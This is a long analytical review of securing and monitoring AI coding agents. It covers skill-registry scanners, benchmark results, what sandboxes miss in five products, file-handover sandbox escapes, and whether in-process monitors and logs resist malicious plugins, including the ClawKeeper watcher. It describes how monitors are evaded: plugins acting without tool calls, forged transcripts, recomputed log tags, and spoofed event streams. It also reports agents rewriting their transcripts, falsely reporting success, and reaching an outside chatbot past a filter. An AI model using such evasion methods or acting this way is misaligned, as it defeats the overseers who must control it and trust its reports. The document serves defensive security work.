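A digital signature adds evidence of who published a component. The publisher signs the component with a secret key, and the runtime can verify that the holder of that key approved exactly these files. But a signature doesn't show that the files are harmless, and an attacker who steals the key can sign malware. All of these methods detect changed files or unknown publishers, so they work best after somebody has established that the original component is safe.

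### Scanning code and reading instructions

Malware scanners look for known malicious files, web addresses and patterns of code. They are good at recognizing password-stealing programs that have appeared elsewhere, but skills often contain no code to scan. Only about 10% of the skills in the data from Koc and colleagues included a code file.

Hidden instructions have no standard form that a pattern could match, so newer scanners use a language model to read the text, which can flag a weather skill that asks for passwords. This raises a privacy problem because instruction files may contain confidential prompts. VirusTotal (2026) offers an OpenClaw plugin that scans new files in the agent's folders, but by default it only looks up the fingerprints of instruction files and does not upload their text. A fingerprint can identify a known malicious skill, but it can't detect newly written malicious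 instructions.

Koc and colleagues compared three of the registry's scanners. VirusTotal flagged 7.8% of skills and a program that searches for risky patterns flagged 6.6%. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that uses a language model to assess instructions and permissions, flagged 48.7%. To measure agreement between two scanners, the researchers divided the number of skills both flagged by the number that either flagged:

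J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

No pair of scanners scored above 0.104, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. The researchers conclude that the scanners detect different kinds of risk and that a registry shouldn't depend on any one of them.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the low scores exaggerate the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the pattern program flagged, but it flagged so many skills overall that the pair's score could not have exceeded 0.135 even if that figure had been 100%. VirusTotal and the pattern program disagree more clearly, because they flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common.

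Koc and colleagues also report that SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while VirusTotal flagged 150. SkillSpector returned no result for the other 192, so it flagged every malicious skill it assessed, and the data don't show how it would have done on the rest. Koc and colleagues read the low count as a sign that SkillSpector looks for something other than malware, but the missing results could explain it instead.

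### Comparing declared with observed behavior

A skill's description amounts to a claim about what it does. An inspector can run the skill in a test environment and compare the claim with a record of what happened. If D is the set of files, services and tools that the description gives a reason to use, and O is the set used in the test, the suspicious part is

E = O \ D

meaning everything in O that is not in D. The invoice skill's description would justify reading invoices and sending one email, so an access key would land in E.

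The comparison is only as reliable as the two sets, and a vague description can justify almost anything. The record of the test also has to come from outside the agent, because when Hossain and colleagues tested a browser skill whose main program was missing, all ten tasks were still reported as successful.

### The SkillVetBench results

In June 2026, Hossain and colleagues published SkillVetBench, a tool that combines model review with test runs, along with a benchmark of 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills from ClawHub. A language model first reads each skill in full. An agent then uses some of the suspicious skills in a sandbox, with both ordinary and hostile requests. The verdict changes from "suspicious" to "malicious" only if the log shows harmful behavior.

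The researchers compared their tool with eight others and reported results by type of attack. The table totals these results for seven of the nine tools. ClawScan is the registry's own scanner, and ClawVet is a set of rules for known malicious patterns. CodeBERT is an older model trained on code, and SkillSieve uses several language models that debate difficult cases.

| Method | Malicious skills caught | Prompt-injection skills caught, of 19 | Harmless skills flagged, of 22 |
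|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 15 of 78 (19%) | 0 | 2 (9%) |
| ClawScan | 26 or 29 of 78 (33% or 37%) | 3 | 1 (5%) |
| ClawVet | 20 of 69 (29%) | 2 | 1 (5%) |
| CodeBERT | 31 of 69 (45%) | 0 | 0 |
| Language model given a few examples | 52 of 69 (75%) | 13 | 2 (9%) |
| SkillSieve | 56 of 69 (81%) | 15 | 1 (5%) |
| SkillVetBench | 78 of 78 (100%) | 19 | 0 |

ClawScan has two totals because the paper says in one place that it caught four of the five data-exposure skills and in another that it caught one. Four methods have a total of 69 because the paper gives no results for them on the nine skills that corrupt an agent's memory. The paper's claim that existing methods miss up to 89% of malicious skills refers to ClawScan missing eight of those nine.

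Methods that look mainly at code missed nearly all of the prompt-injection skills, while methods that use a language model to read the instructions caught most of them. This pattern fits what each method can examine, and it is more convincing than the exact rates. The registry may do better now than the table suggests. Hossain and colleagues describe ClawScan as matching known signatures, but by the end of May ClawScan was using a language model to weigh several kinds of evidence.

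SkillVetBench's perfect score deserves more doubt because its developers also built the test. Its reported precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, is 0.96 for one type of attack with 27 skills and 0.95 for another with 19. One false alarm for each type would produce those values, but the paper reports no false alarms. The sandbox stage confirmed harmful behavior in only six of the 78 malicious skills, so most of the score depends on the first model's reading of the text.

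That reading depends heavily on the model. Across four models given the same skills, the share judged vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%. If these were the benchmark's 100 skills, the model that flagged 95% must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones.

The benchmark also applies the label "malicious" loosely to some skills. One example of memory corruption is a program that passes users' search terms along without checking them, which could be carelessness. The researchers took their malicious skills from those that public scanners had already flagged, so the benchmark can't measure how often a malicious skill gets past every scanner.

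Even an accurate scanner would raise many false alarms in a real registry. At the proportion Snyk confirmed, 19 of every 1,000 skills would be malicious. A scanner with SkillSieve's rates would catch about 15 of them and also flag about 45 harmless skills, so three out of four alarms would be false. The 5% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one mistake in 22 skills.

Snyk claims much better results for its own scanner, saying that its critical-level checks caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. But the scanner seems to have helped find those malicious skills, and popular skills are probably easier to clear than obscure ones. Across ClawHub, the scanner's check for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of skills, several times the share that reviewers confirmed as malicious.

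### When harm appears only in use

Critics of inspection point out that some harmful behavior can't be found beforehand. Koi discovered two skills for a betting market that worked as advertised but had a backdoor hidden deep in the search function. The backdoor opened only when somebody ran a search, so installing the skills was harmless. A careful reader of the code could have found it, but a test run would have missed it unless it included a search.

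In other cases, even a careful reader would find nothing. Snyk describes a legitimate skill that retrieves posts from a public forum, where an attacker has left instructions for any agent that reads them. The skill's files still match their approved fingerprints. The jailbreak that begins the invoice example may not involve an addition at all.

Supporters reply that even when inspection can't settle whether a component is safe, an inventory is still useful for deciding how closely a runtime monitor should examine it. The inventory might show that the invoice skill is one day old, comes from an unknown publisher and has one scanner warning. The monitor could then require approval for any outgoing message while the skill's text is in the prompt, and stop the agent if it reads an access key. It could let routine calls through for a skill the team has used for a year.

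A test by Hossain and colleagues shows what happens without this connection. They installed a skill called "update", which claimed to check for new versions of other skills once a day. VirusTotal and OpenClaw's scanner had both marked it as suspicious, but the warnings never reached the running agent. When the researchers asked a routine question about versions, the agent fetched outside files and tried to install an unrelated trading program, over about half an hour and at least 22 tool calls. The installation failed because the agent lacked administrator rights, but the agent kept going for another seven minutes. A runtime monitor that had received the warnings could have paused the agent at the first download.

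The warnings would have to be selective for this to work. ClawHub rated 37.8% of its skills "suspicious". One was a television remote control, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, with poorly disclosed ways of receiving commands. If a monitor asked for approval whenever any of these skills was active, users would soon stop reading the requests. The specific finding is more useful to a monitor than the verdict. For the remote control, the monitor could watch for commands arriving through the poorly disclosed channels and leave the rest of the skill alone.

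## How much a sandbox monitor misses

An inventory of additions tells an operator what an agent consists of. In several popular agents, many of those parts run outside the sandbox. Supporters of sandbox monitoring and their critics disagree about how much this matters. A monitor confined to the sandbox can miss activity in three ways:

- Some components never run inside the sandbox.
- A command inside the sandbox writes a file, and a program outside uses it later.
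- A shared service outside the sandbox carries out work that the agent requests.

### What runs where in five products

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the host, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. Anthropic also states that command hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If the invoice assistant ran on Claude Code, the model could open the file with the access key using the built-in reading tool, and the sandbox would have no record of it. A sandbox rule against reading that file would not stop this, because the built-in tools follow separate permission rules.

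Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and does not work on native Windows. Even when it is on, users can list shell commands that always run outside it. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, Claude can retry it outside the sandbox, and a standing permission for that command also approves the retry without asking the user. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. Administrators can change these settings, but an operator who hasn't checked them can't tell whether a sandbox log with few entries means that the agent did very little or that its commands ran outside the sandbox.

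OpenClaw's sandbox is also off by default, but it covers more once an operator turns it on. OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed* lists the tools for reading, writing and editing files alongside the shell. OpenClaw's current documentation, *Modes, scope, and backend*, says an operator can require a sandbox for everyone with a certain role. Their new sessions then run in one even if the agent's general setting is "off", and if that sandbox is unavailable, OpenClaw blocks the command instead of running it on the host. Some sessions can also run outside the sandbox when it is on. One setting sandboxes every session except the agent's main one, and an administrator can exempt a single chat unless a role requires the sandbox.

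OpenAI's Codex, the coding program Cursor and the code editor Zed are sandboxed by default. The table compares the five products as they run on a user's own machine. The entry for Cursor is based on its documentation from May 2026.

| Product | Sandbox on by default | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Shell commands | File and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers |
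| OpenClaw | No | Shell commands, file tools, optionally a browser | The gateway with its plugins and message channels, tools the operator exempts |
| Codex | Yes | Shell commands, built-in file operations | Commands approved to run without the sandbox, web search |
| Cursor | Yes | Terminal commands | Commands and MCP tools on the user's allowlists |
| Zed | Yes, from version 1.14 | Terminal commands, web fetches | The file-editing tool, MCP servers, extensions |

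Most of the Codex row is based on OpenAI's *Sandbox*, and the Cursor row is based on Cursor's *Terminal*. Zed's sandbox announcement lists the editing tool and MCP servers among the things the sandbox does not cover. Zed's documentation adds extensions and language servers (programs that analyze code for the editor).

These differences make the phrase "monitoring the sandbox" vague. A monitor in OpenClaw's sandbox would record edits the agent makes to files with its built-in tool, but a monitor in Claude Code's or Zed's sandbox would not.

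A product can also avoid the gap by disabling the parts that would run outside the sandbox. For example, OpenClaw can use Codex for coding. When an OpenClaw sandbox is active, OpenClaw disables the user's MCP servers and the app-based plugins in Codex for that turn. The monitor then misses less of the agent's activity, but the agent can't use those tools.

### Files written inside and used outside

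Even a sandbox that covers every tool has to let the agent's output leave. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes flaws in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or relied on. All three writers work for Pillar, which sells security software for agents.

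Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products, and Pillar received a bounty for one of the findings in Codex. Google accepted two findings in Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because it considered them hard to exploit, since a developer would first have to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Google did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites the technology site Neowin. The need for trust is a real obstacle, but developers often download and open other people's projects.

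A sandbox monitor can record the agent writing such a file, but the write looks harmless, and the file becomes dangerous only when it is used elsewhere. The writes also looked harmless in the backdoor attacks that AgentSpy missed.

Vendors have responded by protecting files that they know other programs will act on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex makes some settings folders read-only even inside a folder where the agent may write. Zed does the same for the data of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. These protections can't cover every program on every developer's machine, and Zed calls the ways to get a file run outside its sandbox "almost endless". Anthropic advises that, after an unattended run, users review the folders they had left writable.

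### Recording who wrote a file and which program used it

Cohen and colleagues propose monitoring the handover itself. Their remedy, known as file provenance, keeps three records: which files the agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read them, and whether that program then executed something. One simple version of the rule can be written as

alert(f, p, t) ⟺ w(f, t) ∈ A and p ∉ S and p runs f at time t

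Here w(f, t) is the last process to change the file f before time t, A is the set of the agent's processes, and S is the set of processes in the sandbox. In the invoice assistant's case, the agent's shell, which is in A, was the last process to change the file. The scheduled program, which is not in S, runs the file at two in the morning, so the monitor raises an alert.

This rule does not need a list of dangerous filenames, and it works as well after eleven hours as after one second. It also requires less than AgentLoupe, which traces a file back to a particular conversation. Cohen and colleagues say that every escape in their series would have produced the sequence they record. That is harder to accept for all seven findings, because one of their categories covers agents that reach a powerful background service directly, and a request to such a service may not leave a file to trace.

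The bigger difficulty is that ordinary use of coding agents follows the same sequence. A developer asks for a script, the agent writes it, and the developer runs it in an ordinary terminal. This meets every condition for an alert even though nothing is wrong. A useful monitor would need to distinguish programs the user chose to run from those that ran without the user's knowledge. Cohen and colleagues publish no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how well Pillar's product does this.

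Authorship can also be ambiguous. If the user corrects a typo in the agent's script, the user's editor becomes the last process to change the file, so the rule above no longer raises an alert, even though the agent wrote nearly all of the text. If a monitor instead records every process that ever changed a file, the file stays linked to the agent even after the user rewrites it, which is the same problem as Agent-Warden's marker never clearing.

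*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) describes a related problem with reading files. A research group wanted a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, to read files that the coding agent was not allowed to read. The agent's shell starts the compiler under the same user account and in the same container. None of the four mechanisms the paper considers can distinguish the compiler's read from the agent's at the file. The reads differ only in why the program opens the file and where the contents go. A provenance monitor has to make similar distinctions, for example to determine whether a program built by that compiler counts as the agent's work.

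The handover may also happen on another machine. Agents can change the instructions that an automated build service follows the next time a developer uploads the project. A monitor on the developer's computer could record the change and the upload, but not what the build service ran, so the service would need its own record.

An operator can try to prevent these handovers instead of tracing them. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) presents ZTAC, a system designed for cases where an attacker already controls the agent and may use it to leave files for the developer's tools to run. ZTAC identifies the actual file behind each name before it decides on a request, checks the file again at the moment of use, and applies the same policy to every program it starts. It contained 72 of 74 test attacks from the author's own collection and all ten incidents that the author replayed. However, it was incompatible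 with three of the seven ordinary workflows tested, including one that saves changes in Git, and few developers would accept that for daily work.

### Services that act for the agent

A shared service is a program that takes requests from several users or programs and carries them out with its own permissions. A sandbox monitor may record the agent's request to such a service, but it does not record what the service does next.

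Some of these services, such as databases, test servers and container managers, run on the user's machine and accept requests from other programs. Anthropic warns that access to some of them amounts to access to the whole host. By default, Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from connecting directly to servers on the user's machine. Users who need a local database can loosen this restriction on a Mac, or run the command outside the sandbox.

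A sandbox monitor can also miss an agent's use of services run by its provider. Codex's shell commands have no network access by default, but its web search tool still works because it uses an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains. The monitor could therefore record no connections while the agent reads search results, one of which might contain a prompt injection. OpenAI says that using stored pages reduces this risk but advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

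The same thing can happen with actions. OpenAI distinguishes between MCP servers that the agent contacts from the user's environment and remote ones that OpenAI's service contacts. If the invoice assistant used a remote MCP server for mail, the connection to it would start at OpenAI. No monitor on the user's machine or network could record that connection, although a runtime monitor might still record the model's tool call.

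OpenClaw can send a session's coding work to a temporary cloud machine called a cloud worker. The worker sends its model requests through the gateway, and only the gateway keeps the full transcript. This setup protects the user's credentials because the worker holds no lasting keys, but a monitor confined to the worker gets only part of the conversation.

Agents that are supposed to be separate can communicate through shared services, as when they left each other instructions in the store of software packages. Shared services can also carry traffic past a filter. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which an agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through an ordinary network service that the filter did not cover.

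### Scoring the invoice assistant

The table applies this to the four events. It assumes, as in the original example, that the sandbox is a container that covers only the shell commands. The network monitor is at the edge of the user's machine and can't decrypt traffic. "Seen" means the record is enough to identify the event, though not necessarily to judge whether it is harmful. "Partly seen" means the record has a trace of the event but may lack an essential fact.

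| Event | Sandbox | Runtime | Host | Network boundary | Store of additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A message jailbreaks the model | Not seen: the text never enters the sandbox | Seen: has the message and the reply | Partly seen: has the text only if it can read model traffic before encryption | Not seen: the connection looks like any other request to the model | Not seen: no component changes |
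| 2. A shell command reads the access key | Seen: records the process and the file | Partly seen: has the command, which may not name the file | Seen: the container shares the host's kernel | Not seen: reading a file makes no connection | Not seen: no component changes |
| 3. The mail plugin sends out customer data | Not seen: the plugin runs in the gateway | Partly seen: has a tool call only if the model called the plugin | Partly seen: records the gateway's connection but not the recipient | Partly seen: records a connection to the mail service but not the recipient | Not seen: shows that the plugin is installed, not what it sends |
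| 4. A command writes a file that a host program runs the next day | Partly seen: records the write but not the later run | Partly seen: may have the file's text but not the later run | Seen: records both, though linking them takes a provenance record | Not seen: neither step requires a connection | Not seen: the file is in an ordinary folder |

The sandbox monitor identifies one event, records part of another and misses two. No monitoring point identifies all four. The host does best, but its partial mark for the jailbreak depends on copying text before the agent encrypts it, as Zheng and colleagues do. Inspection does badly in the last column only because the four events do not include the new skill's arrival.

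The number of events the sandbox monitor misses would vary by product. If Claude Code's built-in tools read the key and wrote the file, the monitor would miss all four events. In OpenClaw, the third event doesn't require a mail plugin. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that an agent with access to the message tool can by default send messages across conversations and messaging services, and those channels belong to the gateway.

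These marks don't show how often each kind of event occurs. The example includes a jailbreak, a plugin and a delayed file because they are difficult for a sandbox monitor. Such events might be rare for an agent that mostly runs shell commands.

### Enclosing the whole agent

Supporters of sandbox monitoring would put the whole agent inside the sandbox, as OpenShell does with OpenClaw. Anthropic offers several ways to do this for Claude Code. A wrapper, still a research preview, applies the shell sandbox's restrictions to the entire program. Containers, virtual machines and Anthropic's cloud sessions also enclose the file tools, hooks and MCP servers. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for an agent that runs fully unattended.

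Running the mail plugin inside the sandbox changes its mark from "not seen" to "partly seen", because the sandbox monitor can then record the plugin's connection to the mail service. The mark becomes "seen" only if the proxy at the sandbox's exit can also read the message. The proxy built into Claude Code's sandbox does not inspect encrypted traffic by default, but an operator can replace it with one that does.

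The jailbreak is still "not seen" after enclosure alone. The agent's connection to the model provider now crosses the sandbox boundary, but an encrypted request containing a jailbreak looks like any other. An operator could catch the jailbreak by decrypting these requests at the exit and checking the text, but would then be monitoring prompts and replies, which is what supporters of runtime monitoring recommend.

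The access key was already marked "seen". On Claude Code, enclosure would extend that mark to the built-in reading tool. The cloud version of Codex goes further. Users can configure secrets for setup, and it removes them before the agent starts work, so the agent can't read them.

The mark for the file that runs the next day stays the same, because the project folder is still on the host, the agent can still write to it, and the scheduled program is still outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that, with every method on its list, an agent that can write to the project folder can change the code there. The mark would change only if the operator also moved the scheduled program into the sandbox, or stopped sharing the folder and inspected each file leaving the sandbox.

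*Tracekit Box* describes a design close to this. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine with only host-controlled exits, and creates a signed record at each one. According to the paper, ordinary sandboxes keep little evidence of what went out, and that evidence is a log written on the same machine by the same operator. A signed record could establish that a certain file left the sandbox at a certain time, but not what a program on the host did with it afterwards.

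Enclosing the agent also doesn't cover services on other people's machines. If OpenAI's service contacts the mail server on the agent's behalf, the user can't put that connection inside any boundary. Enclosure therefore covers most of the components that run outside the sandbox today, but not delayed files or remote services.

### Has anyone measured the gap?

No published study appears to have measured what share of agents' activity takes place outside the sandbox. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, but that figure measures interruptions. In a snapshot of Codex's work from Trębacz and colleagues, 93% of actions stayed within the sandbox's limits, but the snapshot counts only actions that Codex itself took or requested. It leaves out whatever a plugin's own code did, and it doesn't show whether a program outside the sandbox later ran the files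 Codex had written.

The share of activity outside the sandbox would also be a poor measure of the danger. It depends heavily on what is counted, because one tool call can produce thousands of system calls. If an agent performs 10,000 operations in the sandbox and ten outside it, only about 0.1% happen outside, but one of those ten could be an email containing customer data.

A better study would measure how many harmful events a monitor detects with the sandbox's records alone, and how many more it detects with everything else added. Let H be the set of harmful events in the test, D₁ the ones detected from the sandbox's records, and D₂ the ones detected from all records, with the detector set to the same false-alarm rate both times. The benefit of wider monitoring is then

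G = (|D₂| − |D₁|) / |H|

Researchers would have to calculate G twice, once with only the shell commands in the sandbox and once with the whole agent inside it. Suppose a test has 100 harmful events, and a monitor detects 85 with all the records but only 60 with those from a sandbox around the shell. G is then 0.25. If enclosing the whole agent raised detections to 80, G would fall to 0.05 and supporters of sandbox monitoring would have a strong case, but they would not have one if detections rose only to 65.

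The study could start from AgentSpy, by Bühler and colleagues, with several changes. It would have to leave the plugins, hooks and MCP servers switched on, and record programs that the agent did not start, such as the scheduler. It would also have to keep the virtual machine running for days so that delayed files could take effect. For remote services, the researchers would need the providers' own logs.

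The result would still depend on the choice of attacks. A test made up mostly of scripts that steal passwords would favor the sandbox monitor, while one made up mostly of malicious plugins and delayed files would favor wider monitoring. The mix should match the attacks real users face, but the public record of attacks on agents is probably still too limited to show what that mix is.

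## Whether a monitor can be trusted in a runtime shared with plugins

A monitor that has to cover more than the sandbox usually runs in the gateway process, because the prompts and tool calls are there. OpenClaw's plugins run in the same process, so OpenClaw tells operators in its documentation to treat them as trusted code. It also warns that a malicious plugin is equivalent to an attacker running arbitrary code inside the process.

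An operating system protects programs from one another by giving each process its own memory, but it does not separate pieces of code within the same process. The invoice assistant's mail plugin, the gateway's own code and a monitor installed as a plugin all run in one process, so the operating system treats them as a single program.

### What a plugin shares with the gateway

| Shared resource | Consequence | Basis |
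|---|---|---|
| Memory | A malicious plugin can run any code in the gateway, and a bug in a harmless one can crash it | OpenClaw's documentation |
| Credentials | The gateway holds the logins for channels and services, so a plugin could probably obtain logins meant for other plugins | The documentation says where the credentials are; the theft is an inference |
| Hooks | A plugin can add hooks of its own, and could probably alter or disable a monitor's hooks | The documentation covers adding hooks; the interference is an inference |
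| Logs | A plugin could probably change any log file that the gateway can write to | Inference |

These inferences are standard in computer security, but a demonstration on a running gateway would be better evidence.

OpenClaw treats the exposure as part of its design. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026) records that a plugin's ability to run commands on the machine falls within the trusted boundary. Trust therefore depends on which plugins the operator chooses. The allowlist gives limited help with that choice because it checks a plugin's name but not where the code came from. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) recommends that operators who handle private data leave in-process plugins off by default.

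### Monitors that run as plugins

Suppose the operator installs a security plugin that uses a hook to check every email before the invoice assistant sends it. A malicious mail plugin can avoid this check without attacking the monitor. It can send the customer data from its own code, which doesn't trigger the hook or any other check on tool calls.

A malicious plugin could also interfere with the hook itself. OpenClaw doesn't let one hook lift another's block, but that rule is part of the gateway's code, and the plugin runs in the same memory as that code.

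A monitor can also be missing by accident. When a plugin fails to load, OpenClaw records the error and continues with the others. This is sensible for a weather plugin, but if a security plugin fails to load, the assistant could work unmonitored until somebody reads the error. A dependable gate has to stop the agent's actions if the gate itself fails.

Logs have a similar weakness. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in fresh containers. The agents keep their transcripts in files that their own tools can modify, and with permission checks bypassed, two of the three rewrote their transcripts. When the researchers added a forged entry to a saved session and resumed it, all three agents loaded the entry as a message from the user. Tampering with a transcript can therefore change what an agent does next, as well as destroy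 evidence. A plugin that can write to the same files could tamper with them without the agent's help. The researchers tested only one model and did not measure how often such attacks would succeed.

A monitor can make changes to its log detectable. PRISM, a security layer for OpenClaw that Li (2026) describes in *OpenClaw PRISM*, links each log entry to the one before it and protects the entries with a secret key. A simple version of this method calculates a tag for each entry:

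tᵢ = HMAC(k, eᵢ ‖ tᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, tᵢ₋₁ is the previous tag, ‖ joins the two, and HMAC is a fingerprint that only someone with the key k can calculate. If an intruder without the key changes Monday's entry, its tag no longer matches. But PRISM's plugin writes log entries from inside the gateway, so the key is presumably in the gateway's memory. A malicious plugin that found the key could recalculate every tag. PRISM also periodically saves reference points for later checks, and these would expose the change if they were stored where the plugin couldn't reach them.

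Sending each log entry to another machine as it is written is a simpler way to protect past entries, because the plugin can't alter an entry after it has been sent. OpenAI, for example, found that attempts to alter tool records did not affect its monitors' logs. But a malicious plugin can act without reporting anything, and even a perfectly protected log won't include unreported actions.

### One process in the host's records

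A host monitor runs outside the gateway, so a plugin without administrator rights should have trouble altering it. But attributing activity to a particular plugin is difficult, because the kernel records which process opened a file or connection, and all the plugins run in the gateway's process.

Like a monitor at the sandbox's edge, a host monitor that can't read encrypted messages can't tell an email to the accountant from one to a stranger. It also can't enforce a rule that only the mail plugin may contact the mail service, because a connection from any other plugin would look the same.

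Starting a new process doesn't solve this, because the kernel records a child of the gateway whether a plugin runs a command or the model requests one while the sandbox is off.

An investigator could compare the host's records with the runtime's list of tool calls and look for connections that no call explains. This would narrow the search but wouldn't be enough to identify a malicious plugin, because harmless plugins also connect without a tool call, for instance to receive messages or refresh the list of available models.

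One advantage of a monitor in the runtime is that it can name the plugin behind an ordinary tool call, because OpenClaw keeps a registry of which plugin supplied each tool and service. The registry doesn't cover code that a plugin runs without being called, and OpenClaw warns that its ownership rules don't sandbox native plugins.

The attribution problem follows from how OpenClaw and the kernel work. Nobody appears to have measured how often it defeats an actual investigation.

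### ClawKeeper's three layers

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor outside the gateway to address these weaknesses. The system, released in March 2026, protects OpenClaw through skills, a plugin and a separate agent called the watcher.

| Layer | Location | Information it receives | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | The model's prompt, with some scripts | Whatever is in the prompt, plus the results of scheduled scans | Actions that the model agrees not to take |
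| Plugin | The gateway process | User instructions, the model's full input and output, tool calls, settings files | Some unsafe settings; other protection depends on the model following added rules |
| Watcher | A second OpenClaw instance | Messages, context and tool calls sent from the first instance | Further work, by telling the first instance to pause or stop |

The skills are written safety rules, some covering the operating system and others covering Feishu, a workplace messaging service. In one demonstration, the agent refused a request to send login details to an outside contact. These rules have no effect on a plugin's own code, and they work only if the model obeys them. Liu and colleagues also point out that an attacker can tell the agent to remove its safety skills.

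The plugin checks the gateway for problems such as exposed network ports and passwords stored as plain text. It keeps fingerprints of three important configuration files so it can flag unauthorized changes. It also writes a detailed log to a local file, which a separate scanner reads later. In one example, the scanner went through 228 events and found a message telling the agent to forget its security restrictions and open a private key file. This is useful for an investigation, but the scan runs only after the logged events have happened.

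Liu and colleagues describe the plugin as hard-coded enforcement, but their main demonstration of it depended on the model's obedience. Before installation, the agent printed the passwords in a notes file. Afterwards, it withheld them and gave the user the rest of the notes, mainly because the plugin had added safety rules to the agent's instruction file. Li and colleagues conclude that rules in a prompt meet none of the requirements for a reference monitor.

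The watcher is an agent whose only job is to supervise another agent. During each task, it receives a live stream of events from the first OpenClaw instance and can tell that instance to ask the user for confirmation or to stop. It interrupted an agent that was about to change a file with a disguised command. It also paused a long chain of tool calls and stopped an agent that a user had told to keep retrying a failed command.

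The watcher can run on the user's machine or on a server. Running it locally keeps conversations private but costs about as much as running a second OpenClaw agent. A watcher on a server can supervise many agents at once, but the conversations have to leave the user's machine.

This arrangement should resist an attacker who can only send messages to the first agent, because that agent cannot uninstall the watcher. It is probably less effective against a malicious plugin. The watcher gets its information from plugins inside the agent it supervises, and it can pause that agent only if the agent's gateway carries out the order. A malicious plugin might falsify the stream, block the order or send the customer data without reporting it. The watcher could raise an alarm if the stream stopped, but that wouldn't help if the stream continued and looked normal.

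The watcher's model could also be open to manipulation. Li and colleagues found that a permission monitor built on a language model received text that the supervised agent controlled. ClawKeeper's watcher also reads such text, and it updates its skills and memory from the attacks it encounters. An attacker might be able to use these updates to make the watcher learn unsafe behavior, though Liu and colleagues present them only as a benefit.

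### ClawKeeper's results

To evaluate ClawKeeper, Liu and colleagues wrote 20 attacks in each of seven categories, half simple and half complex. They ran the attacks on a clean installation of OpenClaw with the model GLM-5. Two people reviewed each run and counted the defense as successful if it blocked the threat without damaging legitimate functions. The researchers also tested seven other open-source security tools, none of which covered more than three categories. The table converts their percentages into numbers of attacks.

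| Type of attack | Stopped by ClawKeeper, of 20 | Stopped by the best other tool, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 18 | 13 |
| Leaking passwords or other sensitive data | 17 | 14 |
| Exceeding permissions | 17 | 12 |
| Running dangerous commands | 18 | 9 |
| Tampering with configuration files | 18 | 13 |
| Exploiting unsafe settings | 17 | 13 |
| Installing malicious skills | 18 | 12 |

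ClawKeeper stopped 123 of the 140 attacks, or 88%. It stopped more than the other tools in every category, though by only three attacks in the closest one. Its developers wrote the test themselves, which may have favored their system.

The table doesn't show how much the watcher contributed, because all three layers were working together. In another test, the watcher stopped about 90% of attacks at the start and 95% after it had processed 100 new cases. The starting rate is close to the whole system's 88%, but the two tests used different cases, so this doesn't prove that the skills and plugin add nothing. The study gives no separate success rates for them, and it ranks the watcher as safest, followed by the plugin and then the skills, based on argument rather than measurements.

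The study also includes no harmless tasks, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. That rate matters for a watcher that interrupts any agent making too many tool calls in one turn, since legitimate jobs can require many calls.

None of the categories involves a malicious plugin in the gateway. The malicious skills come closest, but a skill has no process of its own and can't access the gateway's memory. The results are decent evidence that ClawKeeper can stop harmful instructions and commands, but they don't show whether the watcher would keep working if the plugins sending it data were compromised.

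### Four layouts

A reference monitor has to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to test completely. The table applies these requirements to four layouts, with a malicious plugin as the attacker unless noted otherwise. The marks are inferences from the designs, since nobody appears to have run the same attack against all four.

| Layout | Where the monitor and logs sit | Checks every access? | Resists tampering? | Small enough to test? |
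|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one process | Both in the gateway, with log files under the same user account | No: a plugin can act without a tool call | No | No: every plugin counts as part of the trusted code |
| Tools in a sandbox, runtime outside | Monitor in the gateway or at the sandbox's edge; main logs on the gateway's machine | Sandboxed commands only | Against sandboxed commands, but not against plugins | Perhaps for the sandbox boundary; no for the gateway |
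| Plugins in separate processes | Monitor and logs in processes of their own | Only if each plugin's sole route out leads through the monitor | Yes, if plugins have no access to the monitor's files or memory | Possibly, if the monitor is simple |
| Remote workers, transcript on the gateway | Both on the gateway | The worker's requests to the gateway only | Against the worker, but not against gateway plugins | Perhaps for the list of permitted requests; no for the gateway |

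The one-process layout fails the size requirement even if the monitor is short. PRISM's plugin has about 980 lines of code, which a careful reviewer could read. But Anderson counts any program exempt from the check as part of the security apparatus, and every other plugin in the gateway is exempt in practice. The reviewer would therefore have to read the gateway and all its plugins.

Sandboxing tools is worthwhile because it keeps an agent's shell commands away from the gateway's memory. It doesn't isolate the mail plugin, which still runs in the gateway alongside the credentials and policy settings. According to OpenClaw, an operator can also run the whole gateway in a container. This protects the host from the mail plugin, but the monitor inside the container still shares a process with the plugin.

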